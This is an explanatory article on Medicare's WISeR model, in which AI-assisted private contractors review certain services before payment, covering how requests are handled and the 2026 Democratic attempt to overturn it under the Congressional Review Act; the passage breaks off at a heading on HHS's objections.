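# The Democratic attempt to overturn Medicare's WISeR prior authorization model

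## Traditional Medicare, prior authorization and the 2026 dispute

In May 2026 Democrats in both houses of the US Congress introduced resolutions to overturn the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a federal test in which private companies using artificial intelligence review certain medical services before Medicare pays for them. Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. The test began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. The attempt to end it failed on 16 July, when a motion to take up the Senate resolution lost by 46 votes to 50, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026).

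The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, presents WISeR as a way to stop fraud and spare patients procedures that do little for them. Opponents see it as bringing private insurers' methods into a public programme that had mostly done without them. Representative Suzan DelBene, one of the two House sponsors, said in *Landsman, DelBene Lead Fight to Overturn AI Model Delaying and Denying Care*, published by Congressman Greg Landsman's office, that a larger version "would be a back door to privatizing Medicare". Her charge is based on a difference between the two branches of Medicare.

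### How the two branches of Medicare pay for care

Traditional Medicare, which CMS also calls Original Medicare, pays doctors and hospitals directly for each service they provide, an arrangement usually called fee-for-service. Patients can choose their own doctor, and doctors who provide more services earn more. CMS argued in the notice that set up WISeR, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), that fee-for-service can give fraudulent billers a reason to claim for more services, including ones patients do not need.

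In each region of the country, CMS contracts with a private insurer, called a Medicare Administrative Contractor (MAC), to process claims and deal with doctors and hospitals. Three MACs (Noridian, Novitas and CGS) cover the six WISeR states. A MAC pays a claim if it meets Medicare's conditions. For many services, those conditions are in a coverage determination, a published document that sets out when Medicare will cover the service and on what evidence. National coverage determinations apply everywhere, but local ones apply only within a MAC's region, so a product may have written criteria in one state and none in another. Only some regions have an active local determination for skin substitutes, which are products that doctors apply to severe or chronic wounds, and WISeR includes them only in those regions.

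Most checks in traditional Medicare happen after care is delivered. Contractors have always reviewed some claims before and after payment, but doctors did not have to seek approval in advance for most procedures, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). CMS's *Medicare Fee-for-Service Compliance Programs* describes one group of auditors that looks for improper payments only after Medicare has paid.

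Medicare Advantage, the alternative to traditional Medicare, provides benefits through private insurance plans. The government pays each plan a set amount per member instead of paying for each service. Because the plan's own money is at stake when a doctor orders a scan or an operation, it reviews such orders much more closely. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), virtually all Medicare Advantage members need advance approval for some services, while such requirements are rare in traditional Medicare. KFF, a health policy research organisation, also found that traditional Medicare shrank from 37.8 million people in 2019 to 33.1 million in 2024 as more people joined private plans. The lack of advance approval is part of the appeal for some of those who stay, as Senate Democrats noted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide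 for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a background paper for their resolution.

### What prior authorization is, and why people fight over it

In prior authorization, a payer reviews a service before the patient receives it to determine whether it will pay. The doctor sends a request with medical records, which the reviewer checks against the coverage rules. In traditional Medicare, the reviewer then issues a provisional affirmation or non-affirmation. An affirmation means that a future claim will probably meet Medicare's requirements, but the Medicare Administrative Contractor (MAC) can still refuse the claim if, for example, the doctor bills it incorrectly.

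Prior authorization is easy to confuse with pre-claim review and pre-payment review. In a pre-claim review, the doctor also asks for a provisional answer, but may begin or even finish the treatment first, as long as the request goes in before the final claim. CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Initiatives* treats this timing as the main difference from prior authorization. In a pre-payment review, the doctor has already treated the patient and billed Medicare, and a reviewer examines the records before the MAC pays. A refusal at that stage affects who bears the cost, since the treatment has already been given.

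Insurers have used prior authorization for more than 50 years to hold down rising costs, according to the Society of General Internal Medicine's *WISeR Act*. KFF calls it one of the few tools insurers have for managing how much care their members use. It can also protect patients from unnecessary operations, which carry the same risks as necessary ones.

Estimates of waste depend heavily on how it is defined. When CMS (2025) announced WISeR, it cited an estimate that waste makes up as much as 25% of US health spending. It also cited a narrower estimate from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit. Medicare spent about $1 trillion in 2023, so the narrower figure is well under 1% of its budget. The 25% estimate covers all US health spending that could be cut without harming quality or outcomes,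 and reviewing individual treatments can address only part of that.

Doctors object to the hours that prior authorization requests take and to the delays and refusals that follow, some of which affect patients who need the care. KFF reports that 69% of insured adults call prior authorization a burden, and 34% call it their single biggest burden in getting health care apart from cost. In Medicare Advantage, complaints have centred on software. Congress has investigated several large insurers, and plaintiffs have sued them, over algorithms that sharply raised refusals of care after a hospital stay and often ran without human oversight.

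The timing of WISeR made this worse, because the Trump administration announced the model in the same week that it publicised a pledge by dozens of private insurers to require fewer approvals. Critics have contrasted the two announcements ever since. CMS replies in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the pledge deals with reviews that have become unnecessary, whereas WISeR concentrates on a small set of services that are open to abuse and can hurt patients. The position is coherent, but it depends on CMS having picked the right services and on the reviews working properly.

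### Prior authorization in traditional Medicare before 2026

Medicare was using prior authorization more than thirteen years before WISeR. In September 2012, CMS began requiring advance approval for power wheelchairs in seven states, and by 2025 it was running several programmes, most of them nationwide. Some accounts wrongly describe WISeR as Medicare's first use of prior authorization, including Norwood's article for healthcare providers, *New WISeR model puts CMS squarely in the preauthorization business*, whose headline ends with the words "for the first time". The table gives the size of the earlier programmes in the 2024 fiscal year (October 2023 to September 2024), from CMS's *Prior Authorization and Pre-Claim Review Program Stats for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

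| Programme | First started | Requests received | Share affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power wheelchairs, prosthetic legs, braces and similar equipment | September 2012, seven states | 193,140 | 72.9% |
| Repeated, scheduled non-emergency ambulance rides | December 2014, three states | 29,901 | 72.4% |
| Certain hospital outpatient procedures | July 2020, nationwide | 422,435 | 79.2% |
| Home health care (pre-claim review) | June 2019, one state | 1,791,226 | 97% |

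Excluding home health, where agencies may start treatment before submitting a request, the total is about 645,000 requests in a year. The list of services was short. The hospital programme began with five procedures that can be either medical or cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. CMS added implanted spinal stimulators and one type of neck fusion in July 2021, and injections and nerve treatments for the small joints of the spine in July 2023. The equipment list had 67 items, 46 of them powered wheelchairs and scooters.

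Much of WISeR's design comes from these older programmes. Ambulance companies can skip the prior authorization request if they accept pre-payment review of their claims, and WISeR gives doctors the same choice. The outpatient programme can exempt hospitals that have at least 90% of their requests affirmed, and CMS has said it will probably offer a similar exemption under WISeR.

CMS also points to the savings. Medicare spending on the ambulance rides fell from $388 million in the second half of fiscal 2014 to $81 million in the same half of fiscal 2024. An evaluation that CMS commissioned found no sign of a resulting increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The spending totals are limited evidence of savings because they have no comparison group and other things were changing at the same time. Spending on prosthetic legs, for example, more than doubled across the period in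 which CMS introduced prior authorization for them, from $17 million in the first half of fiscal 2020 to $37 million in the second half of fiscal 2024. CMS attributes that increase to higher prices and wider coverage. Outside factors could also have caused some of the fall in ambulance spending.

Prior authorization is rare in traditional Medicare, and the Democrats' own background paper uses the word "rarely". The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls WISeR "one of the largest expansions" of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history. The model adds procedures that the older hospital programme does not cover, and it extends to doctors' offices, surgery centres and patients' homes. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet* leaves out every billing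 code already in the hospital programme, so the two do not overlap.

The larger change from earlier programmes is in who decides requests and how they are paid. Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs) used to make the decisions, and Medicare paid them for the cost of the work. Under WISeR, a technology company in each state decides and earns a share of the spending it prevents.

The model currently affects a small part of Medicare. KFF counted about 207,500 people in the six states who received at least one of the listed services in 2024, out of 6.4 million in traditional Medicare there. CMS may add services, regions and companies in later years, which is a large part of why the dispute is so heated.

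### The Innovation Center and section 1115A

CMS could start WISeR without a new act of Congress. Section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which Congress added in 2010 through the Affordable Care Act, already allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to test new ways of paying for and delivering care that aim to cut spending while preserving or improving quality. The Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, usually called the Innovation Center, is the part of CMS that runs these tests.

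The legal term for such an experiment is "model", and the word has caused some confusion. WISeR is a payment experiment in which contractors use their own artificial intelligence as one tool in their reviews, but Representative Greg Landsman, DelBene's co-sponsor, called WISeR itself "a dangerous AI model". CMS chose the six states partly so that evaluators could compare each with other states under the same MAC.

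Section 1115A also lets the Secretary waive parts of Medicare law, but only where a test requires it. For WISeR, CMS waived two provisions that restrict its use of prior authorization, section 1834(a)(15) on medical equipment and section 1869(h) on physicians' services. It also waived any part of them that might be read as limiting prior authorization for other services, or as restricting "what entity performs" it. Without that last waiver, a challenger could have argued that the law did not let technology companies do this work. CMS left the fraud and abuse laws in force. It also left coverage determinations unchanged, which is why it maintains that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers.

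CMS launched the model through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, without first proposing a rule for public comment. This later gave Democrats a way to try to overturn the model.

### Timeline

- 27 June 2025: CMS announced WISeR. (The Congressional Research Service gives 22 June, but CMS's own release bears the later date.) The founding notice appeared in the Federal Register on 1 July.
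- September 2025: The House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment to bar spending on the model. Congress left it out of the funding law that took effect in February 2026, as KFF recounts.
- 6 November 2025: CMS named the companies that would carry out the reviews.
- December 2025: Senate Democrats introduced a bill to stop the model. Four of them also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, whether the notice counted as a rule that Congress could cancel.
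- 1 January 2026: The model began. Reviewers took requests from 5 January, for services from 15 January onwards.
- 6 April 2026: In CMS's *Medicare Program; Delayed Implementation of Certain Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2026), the agency formally postponed review of two services, deep brain stimulation and a minimally invasive operation for narrowing of the lower spine.
- 12 May 2026: GAO concluded that the notice was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that gives Congress a fast procedure for cancelling agency rules.
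- 19 May 2026: Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the first Senate resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 192* (2026). Landsman and DelBene announced theirs in the House the same month.
- June 2026: The House Appropriations Committee again approved a ban on funding, in a bill that later stalled. On 24 June, according to OurCongress' *S.J.Res. 198* (2026), Wyden introduced a second resolution with the same title as the first.
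- 16 July 2026: The U.S. Senate refused to take up that second resolution.
- 8 September 2026: The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published about 1,000 pages of CMS records that it had obtained by suing the agency. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, described widespread delays and denials of care in them. A further batch followed on 27 October.
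- 26 October 2026: The medical journal JAMA published the first study of the model, by Neprash and Barnett. Use of the targeted services had fallen relative to other states, as Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reported. The study could not determine whether patients had needed the care they went without, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.
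- November 2026: WISeR was still running, under a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December. Hanson identified the next spending bill as a possible vehicle for halting it before Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027.

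## How a request moves through the WISeR model

In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS planned to choose one contractor to review requests in each of the four MAC regions involved (Novitas runs two), but it later chose six, one for each state. It wanted firms that had already managed prior authorization for other payers, such as Medicare Advantage plans. The assignments below come from the March 2026 edition of CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025).

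| State | WISeR contractor | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | Noridian |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | Novitas |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | CGS |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Novitas |
| Texas | Cohere Health | Novitas |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Noridian |

The test has two three-year agreement periods. One ends in December 2028 and the other in December 2031.

### The services under review

As of March 2026 the model covered 13 groups of services, which CMS defines by 41 billing codes.

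| Service | Billing codes |
|---|---|
| Keyhole surgery to smooth the cartilage of an arthritic knee | 1 |
| Destruction of part of the trigeminal nerve to relieve facial pain | 2 |
| Vagus nerve stimulators for epilepsy or depression that other treatments have not relieved | 1 |
| Phrenic nerve stimulators, which help patients breathe | 2 |
| Spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain, placed by open surgery | 1 |
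| Slings, artificial sphincters and balloons for stress incontinence | 5 |
| Sacral nerve stimulators for bladder problems | 2 |
| Penile implants | 3 |
| Bone cement injections for fractured vertebrae | 6 |
| Epidural steroid injections for pain from spinal nerves | 6 |
| One type of neck fusion | 1 |
| Stimulators of the nerve that moves the tongue, for sleep apnoea | 3 |
| Skin substitutes for diabetic foot ulcers and venous leg ulcers | 8 |

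Published counts of the services vary widely, mostly because people count different things. Levin-Scherz's figure of 41 services matches the number of billing codes, several of which describe versions of the same operation. CMS (2025) listed 15 services in the founding notice, and also counting the two coverage documents under skin substitutes gives 17. CMS then held back two of the 15 before launch, leaving 13. The number is 12 in Arizona and Washington because Noridian's region has no active local coverage determination for skin substitutes. Virtix Health's website accordingly lists 12 services for Washington.

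The two postponed services did not fit the process well. Surgeons usually perform deep brain stimulation in two stages, and in October 2025 Medicare still paid for the first stage only when the patient was an inpatient. Medicare's coverage of the minimally invasive operation for narrowing of the lower spine is tied to several approved clinical studies, which made reviews harder to run. CMS plans to reconsider both services in a later year.

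Some of the groups are narrower than their official names suggest. "Diagnosis and Treatment of Impotence" covers only penile implants. "Electrical Nerve Stimulators" covers only the operation in which the surgeon removes part of a vertebra to place the device, because the older hospital programme already reviews the version that goes in through the skin. For spinal and bladder stimulators, only the permanent implant needs review, not the trial implant that comes before it. CMS describes many of these limits as initial, so it could widen the model considerably without adding a new group.

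In choosing services, CMS looked for elective treatments that doctors do not normally try first, that already had published coverage criteria, and that cost more than a review does. It avoided frequent treatments, such as weekly physical therapy, and areas such as cancer care, where one plan can involve many linked requests. The model also leaves out emergency care, services that Medicare covers only for inpatients, and services where a delay would put the patient at substantial risk. It does not apply to claims that go through Veterans Affairs, the Indian Health Service or the separate Medicare arrangement for railroad workers.

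### Sending the request to the contractor

A provider (the doctor, hospital or supplier that will bill Medicare) can send a request directly to the contractor through the contractor's web portal, by fax, by post or through Medicare's electronic document system. The request includes the billing code, the diagnosis, the place of treatment and supporting medical records.

The contractor first checks that the request belongs in the model. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), the handbook for contractors, tells them to confirm that the service is on the list, that the provider works in their state and that the patient is in traditional Medicare. If a check fails, or if the patient's Medicare number is missing, the contractor dismisses the request without considering medical need. The provider can correct a mistake and resubmit. The contractor reviews requests that pass by comparing the records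 with the coverage determination and with CMS's list of required documents for that service.

The contractor has three calendar days from receipt to decide, or two days if waiting could seriously jeopardise the patient's life, health or ability to recover full function. The contractor judges whether a case is that urgent, and if it disagrees with the provider, the three-day limit applies. CMS writes in its handbooks that contractors will "typically" answer in three days, but in its published answers to providers' questions it promises corrective action against contractors that miss the deadline. Hanson reported that CMS was soon warning several contractors about backlogs.

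The MAC doesn't take part in the decision, but it must generate a tracking number that links the decision to the later claim. Medicare's claims computers work in batches, so this can take 24 to 36 hours, and a provider may hear the decision before the number exists. An affirmation lasts 120 days. If the provider treats the patient in that time and puts the number on the claim, the MAC normally pays, though new information can still undermine the decision. The affirmed claim also has some protection from later audits. If the number belongs to a non-affirmed request, the MAC must deny the claim.

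### Sending the request through the MAC

Providers used to dealing with their MAC can send it the request instead. The MAC then has one calendar day, "or as soon as practicable", to forward it to the WISeR contractor. This route doesn't change how the contractor makes the decision or what happens to the eventual claim.

Requests sent through a MAC can take longer than direct ones. The three-day limit starts when the contractor receives the request, and CMS warns that the MAC may need additional time to forward the request and return the decision. CMS nevertheless pointed providers to this route at launch if their contractor's portal was not yet open, and it threatened late contractors with payment penalties. CMS clearly prefers direct requests in the long run, because it requires contractors to explain in the decision letter for any request sent through a MAC how the provider can submit directly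 next time.

### Treating first and facing review afterwards

A provider can also skip the request, treat the patient and bill Medicare. The MAC then suspends the claim and sends it to the contractor, which asks the provider for the medical records. The provider has 45 calendar days to supply them, and the MAC denies the claim if none arrive by then. Once the contractor has all the records, it has three days to tell the MAC whether the treatment met Medicare's criteria, and the MAC must pay or deny the claim accordingly. CMS said before the launch that these reviews take weeks to months in total.

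CMS calls prior authorization under WISeR voluntary because of this option. Providers can choose whether to submit a request, but those without an exemption can only postpone the review until after the treatment. They also cannot use this option to get a second review after a refusal, because CMS has the MAC deny a claim without pre-payment review if there is a non-affirmation on file.

A surgery centre that implants a stimulator without an affirmation risks losing payment for the whole operation. When Medicare refuses to pay for the main service, it also refuses related claims, which can include those for the anaesthetist, the implanted device and the operating room. These claims do not need their own requests, but if Medicare has already paid one when the main service fails review, it can take the money back.

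### What a provider can do after a refusal

A non-affirmation comes with a detailed explanation of what was missing or did not meet the criteria, and the patient receives a copy. CMS also requires contractors to suggest clinically appropriate alternatives. The provider can add to the request and resubmit it any number of times, and each resubmission has the same deadline as the original.

At this stage the provider can also ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a clinician who has expertise in the patient's condition. For a knee operation, CMS says this could be a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon. The contractor must try to fit the conversation into the treating doctor's schedule and must reach a decision from it within 24 hours. The reviewing clinician works mainly from the coverage determination and CMS's document list, and turns to specialty guidelines only if something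 remains unclear. The treating doctor should therefore be able to succeed by showing that the patient meets the criteria, but probably not by arguing that the criteria are wrong. Because the conversation is available only as part of a resubmission, a doctor cannot use it to prevent the first refusal.

A provider or patient cannot appeal a non-affirmation, because it is legally only a preliminary finding and appeal rights begin when Medicare decides a claim. To appeal, the provider has to give the treatment, bill for it and have the MAC deny the claim. Either the provider or the patient can then use Medicare's normal appeals process, which starts with a review by the MAC. Before treating, the provider should also give the patient an Advance Beneficiary Notice, a form warning that Medicare will probably not pay and that the patient may owe the bill.

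WISeR preserves all existing appeal rights, as CMS emphasises, but those rights are of little use to a patient who will not, or cannot afford to, go ahead without knowing that Medicare will pay. That patient's only practical remedy is resubmission. A patient with a second insurer can also have the denied claim sent to that insurer for payment.

### Exemptions for providers with good records

Providers can earn an exemption from both prior authorization and pre-payment review, a practice the industry calls "gold carding". To qualify, a provider must submit at least ten requests in an assessment period of no more than a year and have at least 90% of them affirmed. CMS lets contractors lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. Requests for all the listed services count together towards the ten, which helps smaller practices, but a surgeon who performs only a few of these operations a year still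 won't qualify.

CMS scheduled the first exemptions for July 2026, with new ones each quarter after that. Its fraud unit checks the providers' names before the exemptions take effect. An exemption lasts at least a year, during which the contractor may request records for at most ten claims. If one of those claims turns out not to have been medically necessary, the MAC recovers the payment. A provider that loses its exemption gets at least 60 days' notice before the quarter in which reviews resume.

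### What the software does

CMS calls the contractors' software "enhanced technology." The term covers artificial intelligence and machine learning, but also decision rules that programmers write by hand, so it reveals little about how a particular contractor's system works.

CMS allows, but does not require, contractors to build portals whose software nudges a doctor towards other treatments while the doctor is still typing in clinical details, before the request is submitted. Once it is submitted, software may affirm the request without any clinician looking at it, and CMS says it wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. A clinician must review the case before a contractor issues a non-affirmation. For treatment that has already taken place, CMS tells contractors to use both software and clinicians "as applicable". The MAC handles appeals, and CMS gives the contractors' software no role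 in them.

CMS had some reason to expect fast approvals. According to its founding notice for the model, Medicare Advantage plans told CMS that decisions could be almost instantaneous for services with very clear criteria. In its call for applicants, CMS also cited a trial by the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, in which an automated tool processed 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. Neither example shows how often the fast decisions were correct.

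CMS requires the six contractors to apply the document list uniformly but lets each design its own system. Its handbooks do not specify how the software should read a medical record or what level of confidence it must reach before affirming a request. The same record could in principle get instant approval in one state and wait for a clinician in another.

### An epidural injection, affirmed and refused

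Suppose a woman in Ohio has a slipped disc in her lower back and pain running down one leg. Her doctor at a hospital outpatient clinic wants to inject a steroid into the space around the spinal nerves.

CMS specifies what her record must contain. An examination and scans must point to a nerve problem that the injection can treat. The doctor must have measured her pain or function on a recognised scale before treatment, and the pain must be severe enough to greatly affect her daily life. She must normally have had the pain for at least four weeks and tried treatment such as medication or physical therapy for four weeks without success, unless she could not tolerate it. The doctor must also state where the needle will go and what imaging will guide it, plan no more than four sessions a year in that part of the spine, and show that she is in an exercise or rehabilitation programme.

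If the record contains all this, the clinic might submit the request through Innovaccer's portal on a Monday and expect an answer by Thursday. The software may affirm the request on its own. Innovaccer sends the decision to the clinic, with a copy to the patient, and CGS supplies the tracking number. She has 120 days to receive the injection. The clinic then bills CGS, which pays if the claim meets the other requirements. If she later wants another injection, her record will usually have to show at least 50% improvement on the same scale, lasting at least three months.

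If the pain score is missing, a clinician reviews the case, and Innovaccer issues a non-affirmation that identifies the gap. If the doctor recorded a score but the clinic forgot to attach it, the clinic can resubmit and should have a new answer within three days. The request is harder to fix if the patient has had only two weeks of physical therapy. Her doctor can ask to speak to a reviewing clinician and explain, for instance, that the exercises were making her pain unbearable. Otherwise she will probably have to complete the four weeks before the clinic tries again.

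The clinic could also inject her anyway, after giving her the notice that Medicare will probably not pay. CGS would then deny the claim and any related fees. She or the clinic could appeal only after that denial.

If the clinic had never made a request, the patient would have had her injection without waiting, but CGS would then have suspended the claim and Innovaccer would have asked for the records. The clinic would have had up to 45 days to send them, and Innovaccer three more to decide. If the clinic had only forgotten to attach her pain score, it could have sent it with the records. But if the doctor had never measured her pain before the injection, nobody could do so afterward, and the claim would fail. A prior request might have revealed the missing score while the doctor could still measure her pain.

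### Changes since launch

Most of CMS's changes in the first months were small, and several reduced what needed review. In February 2026 CMS removed eight billing codes for skin substitutes, to match new hospital payment rules, and stopped applying the vagus nerve review to patients with sleep apnoea. In March it clarified that one of the epidural codes needs review only when the provider uses it for a steroid injection, since doctors also use that code when implanting a pump that delivers drugs into the spine. It also added two codes for newer versions of the tongue-nerve stimulator. As of March, it had not added any new group of services.

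CMS also made it easier for requests to pass the initial checks. Since the February edition of their handbook, contractors have been able to confirm a patient's identity from just the Medicare number, surname and date of birth, so a mismatched first name need not delay a request.

The most useful change for providers came in April, when contractors became able to issue a partial affirmation for a request that covers several billing codes. The contractor approves the codes that meet the criteria, and the provider has to resubmit only the rest. Previously, if one code failed, the contractor had to refuse the entire request, and the provider had to resubmit the codes that did meet the criteria. CMS gives the starting date as 1 April in its provider handbook and 6 April in its contractor handbook.

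MACs have been adding their own guidance. CGS Medicare's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a web page for Ohio providers, now covers pre-payment review, including the difference between requesting a redetermination (the first level of Medicare appeal) and requesting a reopening of the medical review. In May, CMS issued another edition of the contractors' handbook, which made minor wording changes but did not change the process.

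## Why the Congressional Review Act applied

CMS designed WISeR, launched it and revised it several times without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a fast way to cancel an agency's decision, but only if the decision is a "rule". Democrats therefore needed the WISeR notice to count as a rule to force a vote in the Republican-controlled Senate without the majority's cooperation.

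### How the Act works

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send a report to the House, the Senate and the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The report includes a copy of the rule, a short description and the proposed starting date. In practice, agencies fill in a two-page form and attach the rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024).

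Congress can then pass a joint resolution disapproving the rule. The U.S. Code prescribes the resolution's wording, which names a single rule and declares that it "shall have no force or effect". Congress therefore can't use the Act to cancel only part of a rule, for instance by ending the review of steroid injections while keeping the review of skin substitutes.

The Act appeals to a minority party mainly because of its Senate procedure. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because opponents can otherwise prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic called a filibuster. Opponents cannot filibuster a disapproval resolution that meets the Act's deadlines. Once 20 calendar days have passed since Congress received the rule, 30 senators can sign a petition to take the resolution out of committee. Any senator may then move to consider it, and a simple majority decides. If the motion succeeds,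 debate lasts at most ten hours, nobody can offer amendments, and a simple majority can pass the resolution. If the motion fails, a senator may try again while the deadline allows.

Two different 60-day periods apply. Members of either house have 60 days to introduce a resolution, counting every calendar day except those in breaks of more than three days. The Senate has 60 session days, meaning days on which it meets, to act on the resolution under the fast procedure, so this period usually lasts longer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* explains that the Act also causes confusion by not defining when Congress has "received" a rule.

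These advantages apply mostly in the Senate. The House has no equivalent shortcut, so its majority can decline to schedule a vote. The president can also veto the resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021), a president would normally be expected to veto a resolution against the administration's own rule. Most successful resolutions have come just after a change of president, when a new Congress cancelled the previous administration's late rules. Democrats were using the Act against a sitting president's policy, so they were unlikely to repeal it even though they had a good chance of getting a Senate vote.

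If a resolution succeeds, the rule ends and is treated as though it had never taken effect. The Act does not specify what this would have meant for WISeR claims that MACs had already denied. The agency also may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law that specifically authorises it.

The Act does not define "substantially the same." If Congress had cancelled WISeR, CMS might have tried a new model that covered the same services but paid contractors a fixed fee, and it would have been unclear whether the Act allowed it. Courts are only now addressing this question. In 2017 Congress cancelled a Federal Communications Commission rule on reporting data breaches, and in 2024 the commission issued another. A three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the new rule did not violate the Act. The full court then agreed to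 rehear the case and scheduled argument for 21 October 2026, according to *In WLF Victory, Sixth Circuit Agrees to Reconsider Case* (2026), a statement by the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group involved in the case.

### When an agency does not submit its rule

CMS did not send Congress a report on WISeR. Read literally, the Act would have prevented a fast-track vote, because both 60-day periods begin when Congress receives the rule. Under that reading, an agency could avoid review by failing to submit a rule as required.

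Congress has developed a way around this. A member asks GAO whether the agency's action is a rule. If GAO concludes that it is, a senator has the opinion printed in the Congressional Record, and the Senate treats the printing as receipt of the rule. The Act does not give GAO this job, which grew out of its voluntary checks in the 1990s on whether agencies were submitting their rules. The parliamentarians of the two houses, who advise on procedure, have the final say on whether a resolution qualifies, but they appear generally to follow GAO, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2026).

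Congress first used this method successfully in 2018, when it cancelled a consumer protection agency's 2013 guidance on car loans. Republicans used it much more heavily in 2025, when President Trump signed a record 22 disapproval resolutions, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*. Before then, Congress had used the Act only 20 times. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes Republicans as enlisting GAO to expand the range of actions Congress can cancel. The Democrats opposing WISeR used a method that Republicans had recently expanded.

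### From the senators' request to GAO's opinion

On 18 December 2025, Senators Ron Wyden, Patty Murray, Richard Blumenthal and Kirsten Gillibrand asked GAO for an opinion. According to the Senate Finance Committee background paper, they argued that WISeR prescribed new policies and fundamentally changed procedures in traditional Medicare. They also asked GAO to hurry because the model was due to start on 1 January.

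GAO contacted the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, on 13 January and received a reply on 20 February. GAO issued its opinion, B-337994, on 12 May. By then contractors had been reviewing requests for about four months.

On 14 May, Wyden had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026), where it fills most of four pages. The disapproval resolution cites those pages instead of a submission from CMS (U.S. Congress).

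The printing started both periods. Members had until about 13 July to introduce resolutions, and the Senate had longer to act on them, so the vote on 16 July, 63 days after the printing, was in time. The Medicare Policy Initiative, a project at Georgetown University, suggested in *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* that a vote had to come by 11 July. That date is 60 calendar days after GAO issued the opinion and matches neither deadline in the Act.

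### How GAO reached its conclusion

In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), GAO had to establish that the notice met the general definition of a rule and that none of the Congressional Review Act's three exceptions covered it. The definition comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or that describes the agency's procedures.

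The notice met this definition. It was an official agency statement because the CMS Administrator had approved it and CMS had published it in the Federal Register. It had future effect because it appeared in July 2025 and applied from January 2026. It also prescribed policy, since providers of the listed services would have to accept either prior authorization or pre-payment review, technology companies would do the reviewing, and CMS would pay those companies in a new way. CMS had also relied on section 1115A to waive existing legal requirements.

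The Act's exception for rules of "particular applicability" covers decisions about specific, identified people or organisations. WISeR applies in only six states, but GAO has long held that a rule can be general within a limited area. It had reached that conclusion about plans for managing barred owls in parts of three states and for one national forest, because each plan applied to everyone within its scope. The WISeR notice likewise applies to every provider of the listed services in the six states.

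The exception for agency management and personnel was even less relevant. It covers internal matters such as staff pay, leave and supervision, whereas WISeR changes how Medicare decides claims from doctors and hospitals outside the agency.

The main dispute was over the exception for agency procedure. It covers rules about how an agency organises itself and does its work, as long as they have no substantial effect on the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO accepted that WISeR was procedural, since it sets out how providers submit claims and how reviewers process them. The remaining question was whether WISeR substantially affected those rights or obligations.

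GAO argued that WISeR substantially affects providers and patients because it changes who decides claims. The Medicare Administrative Contractor (MAC) still formally approves or denies each claim, but it must follow the WISeR contractor's decision.

GAO cited *National Association of Home Health Agencies v. Schweiker*, a 1982 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Home health agencies could send Medicare claims either directly to the Secretary of HHS or to a contracted intermediary until the Secretary told them to use intermediaries for all claims. The court held that the change substantially affected the agencies' rights and interests because they could no longer deal directly with the Secretary. In 2000, the same court said the crucial point in *Schweiker* was which staff had the authority to decide.

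The comparison is imperfect because the home health agencies lost the option of dealing with the government, whereas WISeR moves decisions from one private company under federal contract to another. Providers in the six states could not choose their reviewer before WISeR, so CMS did not take that choice away. *Schweiker* supports the idea that a change of decision-maker can matter, but it does not settle whether this change matters enough.

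GAO's stronger argument was about the differences between the old and new reviewers. WISeR contractors use artificial intelligence and, unlike MACs, earn more when Medicare pays fewer claims. GAO reasoned that both changes could affect which claims Medicare pays. It cited a warning to CMS from the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, that paying companies by the volume of services they denied created a "clear risk" that patients would lose necessary care.

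GAO did not find that WISeR had changed decisions. It described the model's eventual effects as unclear and noted that CMS requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision on a refusal. But agencies must submit rules before they take effect, so GAO considered itself bound to judge the potential effects in advance. That standard is fairly easy to meet, because opponents only had to show that WISeR could plausibly change decisions and did not need evidence of wrongful refusals.

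### HHS's objections

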